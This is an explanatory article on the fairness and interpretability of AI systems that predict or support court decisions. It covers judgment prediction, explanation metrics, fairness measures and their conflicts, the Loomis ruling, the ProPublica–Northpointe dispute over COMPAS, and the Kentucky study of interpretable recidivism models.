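# Fairness and interpretability of AI that predicts or supports court decisions

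## What these systems predict, and why fairness and explanation are hard to test in law

Researchers and companies have built many systems that predict what a court will decide, estimate how a defendant will behave, or help a judge research and write. Researchers who study fairness ask whether these systems treat people differently for reasons the law does not accept, while those who study interpretability ask whether anyone can tell how a system arrived at its output. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs extract patterns from past examples, has standard tests for both. These tests work poorly in law, partly because of the data each kind of system learns from.

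Judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from a description of the case, usually text. For example, a tenant who has lost an eviction case might type in the facts and get the prediction "appeal dismissed". In *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, Cui, Shen and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to the 1950s, when researchers fitted statistical models to a handful of US Supreme Court cases on the right to counsel, coded by 26 factual elements. They also count 31 datasets in six languages. In another 2022 survey, *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Feng, Li and Ng rank predicting whether the court will find any violation as the easiest task and predicting the length of a prison term as the hardest.

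A risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. For example, after police arrest a man for shoplifting, a clerk might enter his age and criminal record into a form that returns a score of 7 out of 10. The score estimates the man's future conduct and does not predict the judge's decision.

Research and drafting assistants mostly run on a large language model (LLM), a general model that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers in text. A judge hearing a boundary dispute between two farmers might ask one for earlier cases on the point and a draft of the opening paragraphs of the judgment. Any of these systems can serve as decision support, meaning any output that a judge sees before deciding the case herself.

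A judgment predictor and a risk score may use the same statistical methods and still learn very different things, because their labels differ. A label is the recorded answer that a model is trained to reproduce, such as "appeal dismissed" or "rearrested within two years". Judgment predictors learn from court decisions, while risk scores learn from incomplete records of what people did. Laqueur and Copus (2020) point out in *Machines Finding Injustice* that arrests and convictions measure crime imperfectly, so people in heavily policed areas can receive inflated scores for the same behavior. Court decisions don't have this measurement problem because the files show exactly who won, though not who should have won.

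### Explaining a prediction and justifying a decision

A judge who rejects a claim owes the parties reasons. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) describes these reasons as linking the facts of the case and the law to the conclusion, and notes that readers expect the law to be stated accurately and the reasoning to be sound. The losing side can challenge the reasons on appeal. The reasons also commit the court in later cases. For example, a judge who finds for one tenant because the landlord gave no written notice must find for the next tenant in the same position, or explain what is different. How far statutes and treaties make giving reasons an enforceable duty varies from place to place.

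Machine learning usually offers a different kind of explanation. Suppose a model predicts that the tenant will lose and highlights the words "arrears", "March" and the name of the lower court. If those words influenced the prediction, the highlighting explains the prediction well, but it does not justify an eviction. The month is not a reason to evict someone, and "arrears" does not show which rule makes the unpaid rent decisive or whether an exception applies.

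In *Explainable NLLP*, a survey of 40 papers on explaining models of legal text, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues distinguish a "legal explanation", which gives the legal reasons for an outcome, from a "model explanation", which describes how the model reached its prediction. Some legal scholars and philosophers hold that only the legal outcome needs explaining. Resck and colleagues disagree, and for testing they seem right, because a system could give sound legal reasons for a prediction driven by the defendant's surname, and only an explanation of the model would reveal this.

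A similar doubt applies to human judges. As Laqueur and Copus concede, a judge's stated reasons may or may not reflect her actual reasoning. But she still has to give a plausible justification, and others can hold her to it.

### Does a prediction give a judge a reason?

In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, the Dutch AI and law researchers Bex and Prakken (2021) argue against showing judges a predicted outcome. They address the claim, made for such tools, that if a program has a good record, its prediction is the normal decision, the one most competent judges would reach, and a judge should depart from it only in special circumstances. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, quotes a Dutch judge who expected in 2018 that colleagues would soon have to explain every departure from a prediction.

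Bex and Prakken ask what it would take for the claim to hold. Here "X" stands for the program's prediction and X for the actual decision. The judge wants to know Pr(X | "X") for the case before her, which is the probability that an arbitrary competent judge would decide X, given that the program predicts it. The developers can supply the frequency with which test cases ended in X when the program predicted X, perhaps 85 percent.

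Applying that frequency to future cases assumes that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases will stay the same, and that the program was right on the test cases for the right reasons. Even if all three assumptions hold, the figure still describes a class of cases. Applying it to one case also assumes that nothing else about that case matters, even though the judge has the whole file.

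Their illustration is an urn in which 80 percent of the balls are red and 20 percent are blue. Someone who knows only this should expect a red ball with 80 percent probability. If the person who filled the urn then says that the red balls went in first, the blue ones went on top, and nobody stirred, that is better evidence, and someone drawing from the top should expect blue. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In court, it is most serious when a program is nearly always right on clear cases but often wrong on hard ones. A judge must study the case to know which kind it is, and by then the prediction adds nothing.

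Bex and Prakken argue that a program that predicts rulings cannot be better than a judge in the way that some programs are better than doctors at spotting skin cancer. The doctor and the program perform the same task, and examining tissue under a microscope can show which was right. A judge decides a case, while a predictor forecasts the decision, and a correct forecast of a legal mistake still counts as a success. Bex and Prakken leave risk scores out of their argument for a related reason, which Prakken later explained. The law already requires the judge to estimate the risk of reoffending, so the tool does part of her job and the two can be compared. The reference-class problem remains, because the judge knows things about the defendant that the score omits.

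In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, a follow-up from the same year, Bex and Prakken also concede that they would have no objection in principle to relying on a predictor if judging aimed to minimize errors in the long run and the predictor provably did so. They compare a court with a bank, which wants to limit its losses over thousands of loans and can rationally treat each applicant as a member of a class. But they think most legal procedure aims at justice in the individual case. The dispute is therefore partly about the purpose of courts, and measuring a predictor's accuracy can't resolve that question.

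The best reply to Bex and Prakken is to use predictions to choose which decisions to review. Laqueur and Copus proposed this a year before Bex and Prakken wrote, so it doesn't answer them directly, but it avoids most of their argument. They would train a model on a court's own decisions and leave out whatever should not matter, such as the judge's identity, the time of day and the outcome of the previous case. The model's prediction then approximates the share of the court's judges who would grant the claim. The court compares the prediction with each actual decision and reviews the widest gaps first. If the model gives an asylum claim a 0.95 chance of being granted and the judge grants it, the "degree of error" is 0.05. If the judge refuses it, the degree of error is 0.95 and the case is among the first to be reviewed. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) works out a similar scheme for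 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, and proposes flagging panel decisions that depart widely from the model.

Here nobody treats the prediction as a reason for the decision. It only points the reviewing judges to cases that may need a second look, and they supply the legal reasoning. A false alarm wastes some hours of work. Medvedeva and McBride nevertheless oppose any use of predictors to check a judge's proposed decision. The more serious weakness is that Laqueur and Copus define an error as a decision that most judges of the court would reject, so a prejudice that most of the judges share does not count as an error.

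LLMs add a difficulty because they can produce fluent legal reasoning for any outcome. Bex and Prakken had already said that a judge should treat such reasoning like an article in a law journal, weighing its content and ignoring the fact that a program with good statistics predicted the result.

### Measuring an explanation

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, for example a checklist that adds two points for each missed hearing. For larger models, researchers rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the prediction, usually in the form of highlighted words. Nearly all such methods in law explain one prediction at a time. Resck and colleagues found no post-hoc method that explained a model's behavior across all cases.

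A rationale is the set of passages that an expert or a model marks as grounds for the outcome. Its plausibility is how far it agrees with what a human expert finds convincing, and researchers measure this by having lawyers mark the same cases and computing the overlap. Its faithfulness is how far it reflects what drove the model's output, which lawyers' opinions can't measure. The basic tool for measuring faithfulness is occlusion, which involves removing a passage, running the model again, and measuring how far the prediction moves. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) removed one to four sentences at a time and left no trace of the cut, so that the text read as naturally as possible.

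Two common scores measure faithfulness more precisely. Suppose a model gives the tenant's appeal a 0.90 chance of success and marks two of the ten sentences as its rationale.

- Sufficiency: do the marked words alone reproduce the prediction? If the two sentences by themselves still yield 0.87, they are close to sufficient.
- Comprehensiveness: does removing the marked words destroy the prediction? If the other eight sentences yield only 0.35, the rationale captured most of what mattered. If they yield 0.88, the model had plenty of other support and the highlighting was close to decoration.

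The worst combination is an explanation that scores high on plausibility but low on faithfulness. A lawyer may see sensible passages and trust a model that in fact relied on the name of the lower court. A faithful but implausible explanation looks bad, yet it is more useful because it exposes the problem.

Neither score measures whether the explanation is good law. Bex and Prakken note that there is no gold standard for that, and legal experts would have to rate the explanations one by one. Testing whether explanations improve judges' decisions would also require trials with the people who would use them. Such trials were more common when AI systems were built from hand-written rules. Prakken cites Tessec, a Dutch program that supported officials who decided on social benefits. Before its introduction, 34 of 50 cases contained errors, compared with 18 of 50 after. A before-and-after count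 of that size is weak evidence by itself, but it does measure errors in the officials' decisions, which is the outcome that matters.

Research on judgment prediction has mostly measured things other than fairness and explanation. Resck and colleagues found no standard benchmark for explanations in law. Feng and colleagues reported that training a model to produce explanations tended to lower its accuracy, and that no existing method could guarantee that the explanations matched the predictions.

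### Measuring fairness without a correct answer

A fairness test compares a system's outputs across groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or religion that should not change the outcome unless the law makes it relevant. Most tests measure how often the system was wrong about each group. Counting errors requires knowing the right answers, and most of law has no independent record of them. A biopsy can show that a dermatologist was mistaken, but Laqueur and Copus find no plausible equivalent for checking a judge's decision on whether a workplace was hostile, a party breached a contract or a claimant qualifies for disability benefits. Researchers therefore use the court's own decision as the right answer.

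The "unless" in the definition causes a separate difficulty, because the same fact can be relevant in one area of law and irrelevant in another. A victim's age doesn't affect whether a burglary took place, but it can determine whether a sexual act was a crime. A claimant's religion should not affect a claim for unpaid wages, but it may be central to an asylum claim based on religious persecution. A test that treats every effect of religion as bias will mark a correct model as biased in the asylum case, so someone with legal knowledge has to decide which differences count in each area of law.

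*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines this gap between statistical measures and EU discrimination law, where the tests depend on context. Courts in the EU consider differences in outcome but do not require perfect equality. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by the same three researchers, explains that the size of the difference, the number of people affected and the harm to each of them all matter, and that a defendant can justify a difference by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

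An artificial example helps illustrate the standard measures. Suppose a court hears 100 claims from members of group A and 100 from members of group B, and each claim from A has a matching claim from B that differs only in the claimant's group. The court grants 60 of A's claims and 40 of B's. The base rate is the share of a group's cases in which the record shows the predicted outcome, so it is 60% for A and 40% for B. A developer then trains a model on these decisions, and the model reproduces them perfectly.

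| Measure | What it requires | Result for the perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal rates of positive predictions across groups | Fails: 60 percent against 40 percent |
| Equalized odds | Equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups | Holds: no errors in either group |
| Calibration | A predicted probability matches the observed frequency, here within each group | Holds: every predicted "grant" was a grant |
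| Counterfactual test | Changing one legally irrelevant detail leaves the output unchanged | Fails for at least 20 pairs of twins, if the change hides every sign of the group |

A false positive here is a claim that the court refused and the model predicted as granted. The true positive rate is the share of granted claims that the model got right. Both definitions take the court's decision as the truth, and the algebra shows what follows. Let Y be the court's decision, Ŷ the model's prediction and G the group. Equalized odds requires

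P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

If Ŷ always equals Y, both sides are 0 when y = 0 and 1 when y = 1, so the equation holds however the court treated group B. Demographic parity does not condition on Y. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B), which a perfect copy satisfies exactly when the court itself granted claims at equal rates in both groups.

The example follows a general point in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. Its authors call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its labels without error always satisfies it. Of 20 measures in a 2018 review by Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin, 13 fit that description, among them equalized odds and calibration. Such measures are still useful, because they detect bias that a model adds to the record. Bias that the record already contains passes straight through them. (Once a model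 makes mistakes and the base rates differ, the measures also begin to conflict with one another, as the dispute over the American risk score COMPAS made plain.)

Demographic parity detects the copied gap only because the example assumes that the claims are identical. Real claims differ, so a researcher who sees rates of 60 and 40 percent cannot tell from the totals whether the court was prejudiced or group B brought weaker claims. Conditional demographic parity addresses this by comparing only similar claims, such as those of the same type and value, but the result depends on which factors are chosen. If group B's claims are smaller because employers pay its members less, comparing only claims of equal value hides part of the disadvantage.

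Few real cases are nearly identical, so a counterfactual test creates matching pairs. The tester changes one detail of a real case, such as a name or a pronoun, and runs the model again. Santosh and colleagues did this with the name of the lower court. The test can miss bias because a model can pick up a person's group from other details. If the tester changes the word "woman" but leaves a maternity ward in the text, the output may stay the same only because the maternity ward still indicates the person's gender.

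The example also quantifies the weakness in the outlier scheme. Suppose a review model can tell these claims apart only by group, so it predicts 0.6 for every claim from A and 0.4 for every claim from B. Granting a B claim then has a degree of error of 0.6, and refusing one has a degree of error of 0.4. For A the figures are reversed. The court would therefore send granted B claims and refused A claims for review first, and if the reviewers shared the majority's view, the gap between the groups would grow. Removing the group and everything that reveals it from the model's inputs would fix this by bringing both predictions to 0.5, but someone would have to know to do so.

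Overall accuracy can also mislead. If a court dismisses 80 of every 100 appeals, a program that always predicts "dismissed" is right 80 percent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each outcome so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones. F1 combines the share of predictions of an outcome that were correct with the share of actual cases with that outcome that the model identified. The program that always predicts "dismissed" scores 0.89 on dismissals and zero on successful appeals, for a macro-F1 of about 0.44, while a program that perfectly reproduces a biased court's decisions scores 1.

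### How bias gets in

Bias can enter a system, or the decisions people make with it, in six ways. Feng and colleagues warn that labels carry bias when the judges who produced them acted on their own views about race or sex. The selection of recorded cases can also distort what a model learns. In an example from Laqueur and Copus, a parole board has data on reoffending only for the prisoners it released, but applies the resulting score to everyone. The writer of the input can slant it, and this is usually the deciding court, which writes the facts section of its judgment after or alongside the decision. Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers used data from before the judgment. A model that is not given race can still sort people by a proxy such as postcode, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Small groups supply few examples, so a model can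 be much less accurate for them even if every label is sound. Finally, judges may use the same output unevenly, following a high score for one defendant and finding a reason to set it aside for another.

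## Sentencing with COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that several American states use. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, designed it to help corrections departments supervise offenders and plan their treatment. Judges later began to see the same scores when deciding on bail and sentences.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known ruling on such scores, describes how COMPAS works in that state. Corrections staff interview the defendant and consult the criminal file. The software then returns three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending at all, and reoffending violently. A separate section lists needs such as housing or treatment for addiction. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an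 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Staff attach the scores to the presentence report, which the judge reads before sentencing.

### The Loomis case

Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. All three of his COMPAS scores were high. The presentence report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless cited Loomis's scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

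Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check the secret formula's accuracy, the score described a group and not him, and the formula took his sex into account.

The court answered Loomis's complaint about secrecy by saying that he had seen everything the judge saw. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes. This answers only part of his complaint, because a defendant can correct a wrong arrest count, but neither he nor the judge can find out whether the formula gives too much weight to arrests in his teens. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court acknowledged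 that Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool's accuracy on its own population.

The court largely accepted the point about groups. It quoted guidance from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offense. This is the reference class problem that Bex and Prakken illustrated with their urn. To address it, the court let judges use the score as one factor among several and expected them to depart from it where it did not fit, as the department expected its own staff to do in about 10 percent of cases.

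The secrecy of the formula mattered to Loomis's complaint about sex, because the two sides could not agree on how the formula used it. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that men and women took the same assessment, and that the software then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not resolve this disagreement. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been stronger. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law on equal protection grounds because it set a higher age for men than for women to buy beer, even though the state had supported the law with statistics.

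The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence without dissent but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, may not treat them as decisive on whether someone can safely live under supervision, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

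- Northpointe keeps the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and its owners must keep adjusting it as populations change.
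- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community, but not when deciding whether to send him to prison. For Loomis, refusing probation meant prison, so the first decision nearly settled the second. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court gave this great weight. Any judge who lists other reasons can say the same, which leaves a defendant little chance of proving that the score made a difference.

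Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked how it worked and received few answers. Over her objection, the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief explaining it. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. Research on whether scores and warnings change judges' decisions has mostly examined pretrial release.

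### ProPublica's test and Northpointe's reply

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organization ProPublica published a test of COMPAS for racial bias and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and kept those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found wrong matches in 3.75 percent.

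For the main comparison, they used data on 7,214 people over a two-year follow-up period. They counted a new arrest within that time as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
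| Base rate: share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of those not rearrested who had scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those rearrested who had scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scoring medium or high who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant about the same risk for both groups, as the last row of the table confirms. Both sides' figures were correct, but they differed because each side divided the same errors by a different total. COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 2,174 Black defendants, and 805 of them had no new arrest. ProPublica divided those 805 by all 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest, which gives 45 percent. Northpointe's argument rests on dividing the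 805 by the 2,174 who received those scores, which gives 37 percent, close to the 41 percent for white defendants.

Both calculations answer reasonable questions. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway, while a judge looking at a high score needs to know how often people with such scores reoffend.

Some critics objected that ProPublica had set its threshold too low. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) repeated the comparison at every threshold and found that the error rates remained unequal. It also confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate.

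In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an error in ProPublica's two-year files, which many later studies used. ProPublica had removed people without a new arrest if it had less than two years of records for them, but had kept people with a new arrest regardless. This inflates the rearrest rate and the share of people with high scores who were rearrested. It has little effect on the error rates ProPublica emphasized, because each is calculated only among people who were rearrested or only among people who were not.

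The Broward data are also relevant to Loomis's complaint about sex. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. ProPublica estimated that, among people rated high risk, 61.2 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years. A high score therefore overstated a woman's risk relative to a man's, which supports the Wisconsin court's view that ignoring sex can make a score less accurate.

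### Why the fairness measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the unequal error rates follow from arithmetic when base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of reoffenders flagged as high risk, and PPV (the positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend. Northpointe defended predictive parity, which means equal PPV across groups.

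In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them. If a share PPV of all flagged people are correct flags, then for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The number of false positives is therefore

FP = TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, divides this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

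If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the first factor can differ, and it depends entirely on the base rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, and PPV and TPR are both 0.6.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and are flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
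| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. A developer could lower that group's false positive rate to 10 percent without changing PPV, but only by letting its TPR fall to 15 percent, which would mean missing 425 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

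The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if PPV is 1 in both groups, because then nobody is wrongly flagged. A score that flags no one also has equal error rates, but it is useless. In every other case, a score with equal PPV must have unequal false positive rates, unequal true positive rates, or both.

The formula also shows how much of the gap in Broward comes from the base rates. If PPV and TPR were 0.6 for both groups, the base rates of 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants would produce false positive rates of about 42 and 26 percent. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent. Most of the gap follows from the difference in recorded rearrests, and the rest is mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

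Chouldechova summarizes a similar result that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved at about the same time for scores with many values. If a score is calibrated in two groups that reoffend at different rates, the groups cannot have both the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not, unless the predictions are perfect.

The unequal errors can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a court that gives longer sentences to everyone flagged as high risk. If the difference is two years, the Broward error rates imply that Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve almost 11 extra months on average, compared with less than 6 for white defendants in the same position. She notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. It is mathematically impossible to satisfy every fairness measure at once, so someone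 has to decide which errors matter most for a given use.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Both sides in the dispute tested COMPAS's predictions against arrests, so a person who commits a burglary and is never caught counts as not having reoffended, while a person whom police arrest by mistake counts as a reoffender. Using arrests to measure reoffending inflates scores in heavily policed areas, as Laqueur and Copus warned, and also undermines the fairness tests.

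Suppose that 100 people in each of two neighborhoods receive a high score and that police later arrest 60 in each, so the score satisfies predictive parity. Suppose also that police arrest three out of four reoffenders in the first neighborhood but only three out of five in the second, and never arrest an innocent person. Then 80 of the high scorers in the first neighborhood reoffended, compared with all 100 in the second. High scorers were less likely to reoffend in the neighborhood with more policing, but this difference cannot be seen in the arrest data. ProPublica's measure is also inaccurate, because it counts the 40 uncaught reoffenders in the second neighborhood as wrongly flagged.

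Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, tried to reduce this problem in Kentucky data by counting only new charges that led to a conviction. They reasoned that a model trained on charges without convictions is more likely to learn whom the police arrest. Their label excludes many mistaken arrests but misses offenders the police never caught. If police concentrate on one group, that group will still have more convictions for the same behavior.

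### Is the secrecy worth anything?

The number of facts that COMPAS uses is in dispute. ProPublica reported that Northpointe derived its set of scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from records. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of those questions concern needs such as treatment, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs.

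The company was answering Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who in 2018 published *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, with each defendant's age, sex and criminal record. The participants guessed whether each defendant would be rearrested within two years. On average, an individual was right 62 percent of the time. The majority view of 20 people on each defendant was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also built a statistical model that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was also right 67 percent of the time.

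equivant suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested this two-variable model on the same people they used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. In fact they had repeatedly built the model on 80 percent of the defendants and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. The company's further point, that nobody had tested the model on data from elsewhere, is fair. But the result fits earlier evidence. In her Loomis opinion, Justice Abrahamson had cited a 2014 study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and the number of earlier arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did.

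If a secret formula is no more accurate than a short public one, keeping it secret harms defendants without helping the court. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct parts of COMPAS from public data and concluded that staff or software may often miscalculate the scores. Such errors can add years to a prison sentence, and a defendant who cannot repeat the calculation is unlikely to find one.

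Rudin and colleagues also think the secrecy misled ProPublica. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica had fitted its own statistical model to the scores, in effect a post-hoc explanation of COMPAS. In that model, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and broad age band with similar records and the same outcome. Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS does not use age in the simple way Northpointe had described, and that after allowing for age and criminal history, they could account for the scores without race. If an outside model handles age badly and one group is younger, an effect of age can look like an effect of race.

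This criticism weakens the claim that COMPAS uses race, directly or through a proxy, beyond what age and criminal record explain, but the error rates are still unequal. Wang and colleagues report that even a model using only age produced a similar gap between Black and white defendants.

### The Kentucky study

Wang and colleagues tested whether interpretable models could replace scores like COMPAS. They used records of 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six categories of new crime over six months and two years. They compared the interpretable models with complex ones, with COMPAS (only in Broward), and with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points score that many American courts use before trial.

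The simplest model they built for Broward fits in a sentence. A defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger at the time of the charge, one for having at least four earlier misdemeanor charges, and one for having been charged with anything in the last three years. The total s gives the probability of a new charge within two years:

P = 1/(1 + exp(2 − s)).

Zero points means 12 percent, one point 27 percent, two points 50 percent and three points 73 percent. A 25-year-old who was charged with theft two years ago and has no other record gets two points and can check the result on paper.

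Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the two-year predictions, the best interpretable models came within 0.02 of the best complex ones in Broward and within 0.01 in Kentucky. In Broward, two interpretable methods beat COMPAS and the PSA on most tasks. Both produce sets of charts with a curve for each input, and these charts take more work to read than a three-line table.

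The fairness results are less complete. Wang and colleagues tested calibration and compared AUC across groups only on the Kentucky data, because the Broward groups were too small. Their own models were calibrated for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The PSA's raw score for new criminal activity was poorly calibrated at high values, where there were few people, but a rescaled version was calibrated. No model was calibrated for defendants whose race the researchers grouped as "Other", who made up 2.5 percent of the sample. These defendants reoffended less often than others with the same score, so the models overstated their risk.

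Wang and colleagues chose not to test whether people with the same outcome received similar scores regardless of race, the kind of fairness ProPublica had examined. They argued that this measure requires a judgment about whether criminal history is racially biased. Their models may therefore be fair in Northpointe's sense and still have error rates like those ProPublica criticized. The Kentucky data did not include COMPAS scores, so the study offers no evidence that a simple table is fairer than COMPAS.

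Wang and colleagues' results support the Wisconsin court's warning about national samples. The AUC of interpretable models built in Broward fell by 0.05 to 0.12 when they were used to predict general reoffending over two years in Kentucky. The simplest Kentucky model ignores age and gives one point each for reaching two, three and five earlier arrests. Anyone can see from this table, as they could not from a secret formula, that past policing affects the score through arrest counts, even though the outcome it predicts counts only convictions.

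### When simplicity harms a disadvantaged group

A short table has to leave things out, and this can have a cost of its own. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, the setting is a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them. Here the applicants can be defendants whom a court might release, ranked by their chance of staying out of trouble. The theorem compares rules on efficiency, the average chance among those released, and on equity, the share of those released who belong to a disadvantaged group D. The other group, A, is advantaged. The proof needs these assumptions:

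- A person's true chance f depends on features x and not on group, so f(x, A) = f(x, D).
- The better the features, the larger group A's share. If f(x) > f(x′), the ratio of A to D among people with features x is higher than among people with features x′.
- No two different sets of people have the same average by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts people by some features, ignores the others, and gives everyone in a category that category's average. At least one category contains people whose true chances differ.

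Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under these conditions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as efficient and equitable at every release rate, and both more efficient and more equitable at one or more rates.

Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the only relevant feature is whether someone has completed drug treatment. Those who have completed it have a 90 percent chance of staying out of trouble, and the others have 50 percent. In group A, 60 have completed treatment, compared with 30 in group D, perhaps because D's neighborhoods have fewer clinics. The simplest rule ignores treatment and gives everyone the overall average of 68 percent. If the court can release 30 people and picks them at random, about half will come from D. A more complex rule puts the 30 treated members of D first. Everyone released then comes from D, and their average chance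 of staying out of trouble rises to 90 percent.

The second theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership. A court that has full information and cares only about efficiency has no reason to consider a defendant's group. If the rule ignores treatment, however, the court has an incentive to discriminate, because group A's average is 74 percent and group D's is 62 percent, so favoring A could improve its predictions. Treated members of D would then lose out to untreated members of A who pose a greater risk.

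The theorems do not imply that adding a variable always helps the disadvantaged group. If the court in the example released everyone who had completed treatment, it would release 60 people from A and 30 from D, so D's share of those released would fall from a half to a third. The improved rule avoids this by treating members of D differently from members of A with the same record. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that group membership need not be a legally prohibited characteristic and could, for example, reflect where someone lives. If the groups are defined by race, however, using such a rule in sentencing would face serious constitutional objections.

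The first assumption is also doubtful for risk scores trained on arrests. If police watch one group more closely, two people from different groups with identical features and behavior have different chances of rearrest, so f depends on group. The theorems also don't favor COMPAS over a public checklist. If equivant is right that its risk assessment uses only six inputs, then COMPAS, like a checklist, leaves out most of what a judge could know about a defendant.

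## Pretrial release with and without an algorithm

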